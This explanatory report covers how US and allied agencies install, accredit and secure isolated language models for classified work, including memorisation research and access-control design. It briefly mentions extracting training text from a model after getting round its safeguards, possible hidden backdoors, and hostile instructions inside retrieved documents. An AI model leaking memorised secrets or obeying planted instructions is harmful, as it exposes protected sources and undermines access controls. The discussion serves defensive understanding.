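# Isolated large language models for classified intelligence work: security, oversight and military decisions

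## What is an isolated language model, and why do intelligence agencies want one?

An isolated language model is an artificial intelligence program that reads and writes text and runs entirely on a network with no connection to the internet. Intelligence agencies and armed forces want such programs for work on secret documents, which they cannot give to an ordinary chatbot. The best public record of their use comes from the United States. In May 2024, Microsoft switched on a copy of GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in a cloud service reserved for US government secrets. Other suppliers have put models on American classified networks, and some of them dispute who came first.

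### Training a model and using it

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in response to a request. A very long list of numbers, called weights, determines how the model responds. During training, a computer runs passages of text through the model, compares the model's guess at each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. After an enormous number of adjustments, the weights encode statistical patterns in how words follow one another. OpenAI divides the work into preparing the data, pre-training and post-training. Post-training turns a program that only continues text into one that answers questions.

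To use a trained model, a person types a prompt, which is a question or instruction along with any text to work on. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, fragment of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This does not change the model's weights, so the model is called static. In March 2023, *ChatGPT and large language models*, by David C and Paul J, both technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described static models as the normal case. A user can give a static model new information by pasting a document into the prompt, but the model uses it only for that conversation. Getting the document into the weights requires further training, known as fine-tuning.

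For anyone with secrets to keep, putting a fact in a model's weights is much riskier than putting it in a prompt. The model may include a fact from its weights in an answer to any user, but a fact in a prompt stays within that conversation unless somebody keeps a copy of the prompt.

### Levels, compartments and need to know

President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set out the American system of secrecy. It has three levels, which differ in the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak:

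- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

A person may read a classified file only if an agency has judged them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and someone in the government has determined that they need that specific information for a lawful and authorised task. This last condition is called need to know. Because of it, a colonel with a top secret clearance who works on Korea is not entitled to read the top secret files on Venezuela. For information under exceptional threat, a few senior officials may also create special access programs, which admit only a small number of people and impose stricter rules than the information's classification level would otherwise require. The general term for a subset of secrets restricted in this way is a compartment.

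Two provisions of the order affect the use of language models. Anyone who summarises a classified document must carry its markings over to the summary, so a machine-written summary needs correct markings too. Individually unclassified pieces of information may also become classified as a collection if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone. People use language models to combine scattered pieces of text, so a model could produce classified information from unclassified documents without anyone intending it to.

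### Why an ordinary chatbot will not do

David C and Paul J pointed out that a question to a chatbot can be sensitive because of who asks it and when, and gave the example of a chief executive asking how best to lay off an employee. The same applies to an intelligence analyst who follows a foreign navy and asks a public chatbot how deep the water is at a particular pier. The depth may be printed on a chart that anyone can buy, but the agency's interest in it that week is secret. David C and Paul J added that a supplier can piece together many questions from one login, and the analyst's questions might together reveal the outline of an operation.

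They also thought that most people were wrong to fear that a chatbot would learn a secret from one user and repeat it to the next, which a static model does not do. The supplier, however, sees and stores the question, and may later use it to train a new version. Stored questions can also leak, or pass to a new owner if another firm buys the supplier.

Under OpenAI's current policy, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but by default it excludes business customers' data. OpenAI stores consumer content on its own and its contractors' systems in the United States and around the world. A limited number of authorised staff and contractors may read it for purposes such as investigating abuse or handling legal matters. OpenAI erases deleted conversations within 30 days unless it has to keep them for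 legal or security reasons. This exception matters in practice. During its dispute with the *New York Times*, OpenAI had to explain to customers how a court order affected the data it held. The company asks consumers not to enter sensitive information that they would not want someone to review.

Officials do not always follow such advice. In February 2026 Senator Charles Grassley (2026) wrote to the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends US civilian government networks. He asked about a Politico report that the director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The agency said the director had permission for "short-term and limited" use. Nobody has alleged that the files were classified, but the case suggests that a ban on public chatbots will be hard to maintain among people who have nothing comparable at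 work.

### The GPT-4 service of May 2024

Microsoft put a large language model on an isolated network so that intelligence agencies could use it with classified information. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) describes the project, based on an interview with William Chappell, the company's chief technology officer for strategic missions. Chappell's team began in 2022, unsure how to proceed, and spent 18 months on the work, which included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. The service went live on May 2, 2024, behind an air gap, meaning that its network has no connection to the internet or other less protected networks. About 10,000 people could in theory have used it, but Chappell gave no count of actual users.

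The model was static. Chappell explained that it could read files without learning from them, which kept it "clean" of secret information. This precaution was sensible but not unusual, since by David C and Paul J's account the public models did not learn from questions as they answered them either. The Microsoft service differed because it ran on an air-gapped network reserved for the government, so stored prompts did not go back to OpenAI to train its next model.

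Microsoft claimed that the service was the first major language model to operate fully separated from the internet. The claim depends on the word "major". A year earlier, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*, the data company Scale AI had announced a first of its own, for the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Scale's platform, Donovan, used human feedback to fine-tune its technology continuously, whereas Microsoft's design was static. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also claims a first. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called it the first "frontier AI company" to deploy its models on classified networks. Anthropic dates its support for the military to June 2024, a month after Microsoft's launch. All three claims can be true if they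 are qualified enough, so they do little to establish who was first.

When the Microsoft service went live, it still lacked accreditation, the official decision that a system is secure enough to handle data of a given classification. FedScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* (2025) described the 2024 version as a deployment for testing by the Defense Department, a more modest account than the first headlines gave. Eight months after the launch, on January 16, 2025, Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced that the OpenAI service and 25 other products were approved to operate in its Top Secret cloud under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the agencies' rules for accepting the risks of a computer system. The service now offered the newer GPT-4o. Customers could also fine-tune models on their own data, so the clean, static model of 2024 had become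 one option among several.

The Secret cloud followed in February. Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, reported approval there at Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's cloud security level for data up to secret. In January 2026 the company added a much stronger model to both clouds, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026). These announcements describe approvals and features but contain no figures on how many analysts use the service or what they have gained from it.

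### The work agencies have in mind

Intelligence agencies want these models partly because they collect more data than their staff can read. Chappell told reporters that government customers were "swimming in data". Competition between countries is another reason. Sheetal Patel, an assistant director of the CIA, told a conference in April 2024 that there was a race to be the first country to use generative AI on its intelligence, and that she wanted the United States to win. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping the systems they field controllable and the lines of accountability clear, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

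Suppliers and officials have named these uses:

- searching large stores of documents, sorting them, and picking out the people and places they mention
- translating documents and turning recorded speech into text
- summarising long or numerous reports
- drafting, which ranges from office paperwork to military orders
- writing computer code and looking for weaknesses in it
- warning, for instance by sifting public reports for events that need a person's attention
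- planning, including simulations, tests of a plan against different scenarios, and comparisons of options

Most of this information comes from vendors, and a product page is poor evidence of daily use. Some accounts are more concrete. Phillips described a contract under which Scale AI and Microsoft would help the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific summarise large volumes of information and draft operations plans. Amodei wrote that the military and other agencies already used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

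The analyst who follows the foreign navy might start the morning with sixty overnight reports: intercepted radio traffic in two languages, notes on satellite photographs, and some local press. The analyst asks the model to translate them, list every mention of two particular submarines with its time and source, and mark where the reports contradict one another. The model returns the list within minutes. Before writing the assessment, the analyst opens the originals behind the four entries that matter and finds that one refers to a different boat with a similar name. Without this check, the assessment would include the wrong boat.

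### No internet, a government cloud, or out of the supplier's reach

People call a model "isolated" when they mean quite different arrangements, and a model can have one of these properties without the others.

An air gap cuts a model off from the internet, but it doesn't determine who uses the model or maintains its machines. Chappell described the 2024 service as having no internet connection and running on a special network that only the US government could reach.

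A restricted government cloud limits who may log in and sets security standards for the supplier, but it need not be cut off from the internet or cleared for secrets. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is one such platform. When the Pentagon added ChatGPT to it, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) put the platform's users at 3 million civilian and military staff. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that this version of ChatGPT, added after months of security testing, is approved only for unclassified work. Microsoft also sells an ordinary government cloud alongside its two classified ones.

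Whether the supplier can reach the model is a separate question, and there is often more than one supplier. The company that trained a model may have no access to it while the company that hosts it does. Microsoft promises that prompts and answers in its Top Secret cloud are not available to OpenAI, but Microsoft itself provides that cloud. Claude reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, which operated the platforms and servers, according to Fortune (2026). An agency could exclude both the trainer and the host by running a model on its own computers, which David C and Paul J expected in 2023 to be very expensive. The model's maker could not reach it there, even if the machine had an internet connection.

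### Two disputes

Microsoft tells its classified customers that their data "remains secure". The air gap supports part of that promise because it closes the route by which questions to a public chatbot leave the building. The rest depends on how well the suppliers built the system and how well officials checked it, and the checking can be weak. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, found that US reviewers authorised a large Microsoft government cloud product although the company had never fully explained how it protects data moving between servers. That product went through FedRAMP, the general federal approval programme, whereas the Top Secret cloud was reviewed under other rules and out of public view. The case is still a reason not to treat an accreditation as proof of security. An air gap also doesn't protect against a cleared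 user who asks for another compartment's secrets, or against a hostile document already carried inside.

Critics also warn that a perfectly secure model may still give bad advice. In April 2024, days before the Microsoft launch, the chief data scientist of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, called language models "a really sketchy technology for analysts who have a profound obligation to be right". The Stack took the remark from a journalist's account of a talk by the official, whom GCHQ identifies only as "Adam C". He also held that apparent reasoning by these models always turned out to be memorisation, and doubted that anyone would still be discussing them in two to four years. Both judgements now look wrong, since the models on classified networks do reason through problems in many steps and agencies are adopting more of them. But analysts have the same obligation to be right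 when they use a stronger model, and isolation does not make a model's answers more accurate. An air gap controls where information can travel, but does not affect whether the second submarine in the summary is the right one, or what a commander does after reading that it has left port.

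## How is a model installed, tested and updated on a classified network?

A classified network has no connection to a language model's supplier, so staff have to bring the model in as files, find a computer to run it, test it and get official permission to use it. They repeat most of these steps for each new version. The best public description of how the US Defense Department does this is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit over the department's ban on Anthropic. According to the order, Anthropic's only role is to hand its model over to the department or one of its main contractors. Cloud firms and the department then test it. Much of this account rests on evidence from Anthropic, but the department did not contest it despite having strong reason to.

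### From the supplier's files to the analyst's screen

The agency first chooses a model and version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. Anthropic makes a separate line of models called Claude Gov for national security users, which the Defense Department began using in March 2025.

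The model arrives as large files of weights and a smaller program to run them. Staff would normally inspect these on a separate machine. Some older weight formats can carry code that runs when somebody opens the file, so a careful agency insists on a format that holds only numbers. Staff also calculate a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if even one digit in the file changes, and compare it with the supplier's. A match shows that the file is the one the supplier sent, but it doesn't rule out earlier tampering with the weights.

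Someone can then carry the files into the classified network on a disk or send them through a one-way link, which has a transmitter at the unclassified end and only a receiver at the classified end. Because nothing can travel back, the receiver can't request a damaged piece again, so the sender adds extra data that lets the receiver repair errors. DoD guidance on connecting to military networks covers these transfers under the term "cross domain solutions". It also covers scans when a system first connects and monitoring afterwards.

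The model must run on a computer that the government has approved for classified data. For data up to secret, official rules require a dedicated cloud in a building approved for classified work, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. That cloud may connect only to SIPRNet, the military's own network for secret data. The rule also covers the administrators' controls, so an engineer cannot log in from the company's head office to fix a fault.

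Once the model can answer prompts, engineers connect it to software that analysts already use, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an agent, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

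### How large the files are

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. To answer quickly, it needs all its weights in the memory of the specialised processors that run it. An Nvidia H200 processor has 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eight. Together they hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for the documents and conversations that the model is processing. That may not be enough if many analysts paste in long reports at once, so a busy agency would need more machines. Engineers can also store each weight in half a byte, which halves the memory the weights need but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

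The files total 1,000 gigabytes, or 8,000 gigabits. A one-way link that carries one gigabit per second moves them in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Sending everything twice as a precaution takes about 4.4 hours.

### Impact Levels and permission to operate

Getting permission to switch the model on takes much longer. The Defense Department sorts cloud services by the most sensitive data they may hold. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, defines four Impact Levels:

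- Level 2: information that the department has approved for public release, such as public websites.
- Level 4: controlled unclassified information, meaning material that is not secret but that the government still restricts.
- Level 5: controlled unclassified information and national security systems, which are computer systems for purposes such as intelligence or the command of forces.
- Level 6: classified information up to secret.

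Pentagon announcements also mention a Level 7, for top secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a "semi-official term". An earlier edition of the official guide had a section on services above secret, but the editors removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Intelligence agencies approve their top secret systems under their own directive, which is how Microsoft's Top Secret cloud was approved.

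The military approves cloud services in two stages. In the first, DISA checks a service against its requirements, now in the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), and grants it a provisional authorisation. The authorisation covers only that service, so a company may have one product cleared for classified data and another that is not.

The unit that wants to use the service then needs an Authorization to Operate from a designated official. At the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), this official can also refuse or allow testing for a limited period. The official may build on an existing provisional authorisation from DISA. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises its own authorisation to military customers as a way to shorten their review.

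These decisions follow the Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon's AI site, ai.mil, lists as DoD Instruction 8510.01. In September 2025 the department unveiled a five-phase replacement, saying the old framework relied too heavily on static checklists and manual work (Breaking Defense, *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*, 2025). Nearly a year later, *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) still treated the old framework as governing the Authorization to Operate, and reported criticism of the process as slow, duplicative and ineffective.

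Accreditation mainly assesses security. The guide that adapts the DoD's rules to artificial intelligence (DoD, 2025) deals with cybersecurity risk. A model can pass that kind of review and still make errors, such as mistaking one submarine for another.

### Testing the model's answers

According to the District Court, the cloud providers and the department run security tests and independent evaluations on each new Claude model before they approve it for operational use on the department's systems. The evaluators give the model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its behaviour with model baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise this testing, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

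A test for the analyst who follows a foreign navy might use last year's reports on two submarines, for which the analysts already have a correct list of sightings. The evaluators would count the sightings each model missed and those it assigned to the wrong submarine. They would also ask the same question several times, because a model that selects its words by probability can give a different answer each time. A contractor complained in March 2026 that xAI's Grok did this, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

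The public record shows little about how demanding the real tests are, and the department has cast some doubt on them. The Pentagon memorandum that justified the ban warned that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The court noted that the department had not discussed in its file why its own testing would fail to find them. The department conceded in the case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so if its tests cannot detect a hidden bias in Claude, they will probably miss one in the replacements too.

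Jin and Kapusta (2025) have proposed a more systematic process for the department, in which a team must support explicit claims about a system. The process is meant to get useful systems into service quickly without missing critical risks, two aims that conflict whenever a new model comes out.

### Why a new model arrives late

A static model does not improve after installation. The court explained that Anthropic cannot update Claude the way companies update conventional software. The company has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one, and testing starts again. Under a procedure called *Cybersecurity Assessment and Authorization*, Air Force staff must also repeat the authorisation process when a modification affects a system's cybersecurity risk or when the existing authorisation expires.

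Replacing a model's files takes far less time than recertifying the systems that use it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", and the magazine put the time at minutes. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

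Some recent delays have been much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft's isolated copy went live 14 months later, still without accreditation. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was available in an accredited Top Secret service eight months later. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and reached both of Microsoft's classified clouds the next month. The delays probably shrank because Microsoft already had approval for the service around the model, so reviewers had less new material to examine.

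A model's first installation on a platform still takes time, even if the platform is unclassified. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that in June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, in "early July". Tucker reported that it joined on August 31, after security testing ended.

Until a newer model is installed, analysts work with one that has no information about events after its training. If a foreign navy launches a new class of submarine, the analyst has to paste in a description, or the model may mistake the boat for an older type. The model is also weaker than those available outside the network. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave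 this as a reason not to depend on a single supplier, whose model might fall behind. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. That official attributed the difference to features GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, rather than to the age of its models.

Replacing a model disrupts the work that depends on it. After the order to remove Claude, some Pentagon staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel, an official told Reuters. Maven used many prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. Developers risked losing the agents they had made to sift data.

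Users also had to relearn which answers to check, because each model makes different mistakes. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made new ones. A slightly better model may therefore not be worth installing immediately if it requires weeks of retesting and leaves staff unsure where to expect errors.

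### A supplier's model or downloadable weights

Claude, GPT and Gemini are closed models, whose makers give the weights only to chosen partners. An agency that wants one usually runs it on a contractor's cloud and depends on both the contractor and the model's maker for the next version. The agency can instead use a model whose weights anyone can download. It can then keep a copy permanently, alter it, study how it works inside and run it on its own machines. But it has to find the engineers, and adapt and test the model without a supplier to share responsibility.

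By the calculation above, a small team could run a trillion-weight model on one machine with eight processors, so the hardware need not be as expensive as David C and Paul J expected in 2023. Most of the money probably goes to skilled staff and to the extra machines needed for thousands of users.

Downloadable models may also be weaker than the best closed ones, particularly for an agency that rules out weights from a rival country.

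How much a downloadable model's lag behind closed models matters depends on how long each takes to approve. Suppose the best downloadable model an agency will accept is six months behind the best closed one. The agency can approve it in one month but needs eight for the closed model, because it must also review a contractor's cloud and contracts. On the day each goes into use, the downloadable model is then about seven months behind the best available, and the closed one eight. If both take a month to approve, the closed model keeps its six-month lead. The GPT-5.2 case suggests that large suppliers with an accredited cloud can now get models approved that quickly, which favours closed models for any agency willing to depend on the supplier.

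The Pentagon wants both open and closed models. Michael called open-source models a new effort for the department when he announced its May 2026 agreements with companies including Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs. Both companies develop models with downloadable weights.

### Which models run on American classified networks

Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 was for the intelligence agencies. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that a November 2024 deal brought Claude to the military through Palantir and Amazon and covered a Level 6 environment. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

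OpenAI, Google and xAI won contracts with the same ceiling that summer. But only Anthropic's models were then part of the department's classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Michael later called the department's reliance on a single model a mistake.

On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for the classified networks. Courts have since ruled for each side in separate challenges, most recently for the Pentagon (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

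On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms for Levels 6 and 7: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Several of these firms mainly supply clouds or chips rather than models. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some firms were still finalising their contracts, and the department did not say when the models would be available. DefenseScoop could not establish which firms already had full authorisation. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

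On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best. Neither remark comes from a controlled comparison, and Michael was defending the department's decision.

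The move now appears to be complete. On October 5 a Pentagon official said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was just over seven months after Hegseth's order, longer than the six months allowed but well short of the 12 to 18 months Saunders had suggested for a replacement system. Genbeta, drawing on the BBC's reporting, wrote that Claude was still in Maven after the end-of-August deadline and that the military used it until late September, including for operations against Iran. This does not fit Michael's account. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was also reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, and it is unclear whether the October statement covers that use.

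GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 for unclassified work up to Level 5. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August the Pentagon expanded it beyond Google's Gemini to include ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Because the platform is for unclassified work, these figures don't show how many analysts use a model with secrets, though people sometimes cite them as a measure of military AI in general.

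### NATO and France

Other governments have announced purchases but given less detail about testing. In April 2025 NATO's military headquarters said it had bought a version of Maven, which includes language models, for the command that runs the alliance's operations. That November, NATO's communications agency ordered an air-gapped version of Google's cloud for the alliance's analysis and training centre in Poland.

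In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models, to run Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Using a domestic supplier makes the ministry less vulnerable to a foreign company changing its mind, but the ministry still has to test each new model before its analysts can rely on it.

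## How can a model use secret documents without showing them to the wrong person?

An agency with a model approved for classified data must decide how the model will access the documents. If the agency trains the model on them, analysts could ask about anything in the files, but any user might also extract secrets from compartments they don't belong to.

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) cites two former CIA analysts on this problem. Brian Raymond, who now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for AI systems, said that "compartmentalization goes out the window" with a model that has taken in secret documents, because an Iraq analyst could ask it for the real names of American sources in Asia. Emily Harding, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the problem a Catch-22 because a model that has taken in enough information to do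 its job has also taken in too much.

Most suppliers to the agencies therefore keep secrets out of the model's weights and give it a few documents at a time, chosen according to who is asking. The importance of this precaution depends on how much of its training text a model can repeat.

### How much training text models repeat

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store that passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) stresses this difference because a model may have memorised text that nobody can extract. Researchers usually give the model the start of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. By convention, the match must be at least 50 tokens (the word fragments a model works with), or about 37 words, because a model can produce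 a shorter phrase by guessing.

The best current figures on memorisation of ordinary text come from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026). They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 newer ones that it could not have memorised. The model reproduced 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the newer ones. For 10 tokens, the rate on training passages rose to 7.54%, but guessing could account for about a quarter of that. A finer test, based on the probability the model gave to each passage, put the memorised share at about 2.6%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates of 0.1% to 10% for various models.

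These averages include extreme cases. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, although only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Commercial models can repeat long texts too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. Across eleven books still in copyright, most of their trials recovered 10% or less.

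Thousands of websites quote a famous novel, unlike a secret report, so these extremes probably overstate the danger to any one report. But other findings suggest that training on classified files would be riskier than the Wikipedia average. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on text with planted passages. Memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the whole training set, so a model memorised a password better from a small collection than from a large one. An agency's files are a small collection compared with the text of the internet.

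Fine-tuning, the extra training that an agency would most likely use, makes a model more likely to reproduce details that are repeated in the training data. An informant's code name, for example, could easily appear in twenty reports. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data between one and fifty times, then prompted the model with the text that had preceded them. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4% of the items that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost nothing at ten repetitions but 61.7% at fifty.

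*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models memorise more when the data set is small, when training is long, and when the model cannot work out a detail from the rest of the record. The standard precaution is to stop training once results on unseen data stop improving, but this helps least with rare details that are hard to predict, such as a source's name or the coordinates of a safe house. These details are also far shorter than 37 words. A match of that length is a sensible standard for proving that a model has memorised something, but an agency can lose a source if the model reveals a two-word name.

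Testing also cannot establish that a secret is absent from a model. Cooper and colleagues point out that failing to extract a passage is no evidence that the model has not memorised it, since another prompt might succeed. Noor and colleagues also tried to predict which planted items a model would output, using three statistical signs of memorisation. The best sign scored 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

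Differentially private training did stop the leaks in Noor and colleagues' experiment. It limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to each adjustment. None of 9,600 attempts to extract data from models trained this way succeeded. But Llama's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%, on a test where guessing scores about 33%. Gemma 2 2B's fell less, from 87% to 74%. All the models were small, and the researchers caution that larger ones may behave differently.

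### The access rule

The formal rule for who may read what is half a century older than this problem. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the research organisation MITRE, turned the military's rules on paper secrets into mathematics that a computer could enforce. In slightly modernised notation, a user u may read a document d only if

level(u) ≥ level(d) and compartments(u) ⊇ compartments(d).

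To read a document, a user must have a clearance at least as high as the document's level and hold every compartment marked on it. Suppose an analyst who follows a foreign navy has a top secret clearance and holds two invented compartments, HARBOUR and RADIO. The analyst may read a secret report marked HARBOUR, but not one marked HARBOUR and AGENT, because the analyst doesn't hold AGENT. This is true even though the report's level is lower than the analyst's clearance.

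Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts out secure and grants new access only under this rule, it stays secure. The proof assumes that nothing in the system can bypass the rule. They also noticed that someone who adds top secret material to a secret file exposes it to everyone who may read that file. A system therefore has to control where people save text as well as what they open. Later versions of their model made this a general ban on writing to a lower level.

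The safe label for a model's answer is the highest level among the documents that the model read, together with all their compartments:

level(answer) = the maximum of level(d)
compartments(answer) = the union of compartments(d)

If the model reads a secret report marked HARBOUR and a top secret one marked RADIO, its answer is top secret and carries both compartments. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) traces this "high water mark" rule to ADEPT-50, a late-1960s computer system that ran at several sites in the Pentagon. *SPA* (2026), a security design for language model agents, combines confidentiality labels in the same way.

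The rule can cause overclassification. In ADEPT-50 the mark could only rise while a person was logged in, so if an analyst opened one top secret file in the morning, their notes would be marked top secret for the rest of the day. Landwehr warned that routine overclassification would lead to routine downgrading, which would make mistakes and deliberate leaks harder to spot. The same problem arises in a long conversation with a chatbot. Starting a new conversation for each subject keeps a high mark from carrying over from one subject to the next.

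Under this rule, a model's weights must take the highest classification level and every compartment in the training set, because training draws on every document. A person may then use the model only if they are allowed to read all the documents. Adding a document may reduce the number of permitted users but can never increase it. If the files span forty compartments and no analyst holds more than five, no analyst may use the model. The agency could train a separate model for each combination of compartments, but even ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations.

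When officials approve a document for wider use after removing the sensitive parts, someone can check it by reading it from beginning to end, but nobody can check a model's trillion weights that way. This is a reason to keep the strict rule for models, even if most documents leave nothing in the weights that anyone could recover.

### Looking documents up instead

Retrieval-augmented generation means looking up documents for each question and giving them to the model to read. The secrets then stay in a database that can apply the access rule to each of them. A careful system for classified work goes through these steps:

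1. **Splitting.** Software cuts each report into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and copies the report's level and compartments onto every passage.
2. **Indexing by meaning.** A smaller model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "submarine left port" can then find "the boat sailed at dawn", though the two share no words.
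3. **Checking rights.** When the analyst asks a question, the system looks up the analyst's clearance and compartments in the agency's own records. It ignores anything the analyst types about them.
4. **Retrieving.** The system turns the question into a vector too, compares it with the vectors of the passages that the analyst may read, and takes the closest.
5. **Answering.** Software puts those passages into the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.
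6. **Citing.** The answer names the report behind each statement, so that the analyst can open the original. Software adds the label.
7. **Deleting.** When the session ends, the system erases the question, the passages and the answer.

German compares the retrieval step to a briefing in a secure room. In the article's example, an analyst asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf, and the system fetches recent classified reports from a library that covers only the analyst's own work. If the analyst asked about China, the system would find nothing, because neither the library nor the model's training data contains secret material about China.

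Retrieval also makes it easier to handle changes to documents and their labels. The system can use a new report as soon as it has indexed it, and staff can withdraw a report by deleting it. Bell and LaPadula found that raising a person's clearance or lowering a document's level in a running system caused no breach, but they expected severe difficulties with lowering a clearance or raising a document's level. If an agency moves a report into a stricter compartment, a retrieval system can apply the new label at the next search, whereas a model trained on that report would need retraining.

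The method lets the agency decide who sees what before the model writes anything. It does not ensure that the model summarises the passages correctly, and a retrieved document may contain hostile instructions.

### Filtering before the search or after it

What an analyst can find depends heavily on when the system applies the access rule. Suppose an agency holds a million reports and the analyst may read 60,000 of them, or 6%. The system could search all million, fetch the 20 closest to the question and then remove the forbidden ones. If the permitted reports are spread evenly through the results, an average of 1.2 would remain. The chance that none remains is 0.94 to the power of 20, so the analyst would get nothing in about 29% of searches, even though the database holds useful reports that the analyst may read.

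If the system filters first, it searches only the 60,000 permitted reports, and the analyst can use all 20 results.

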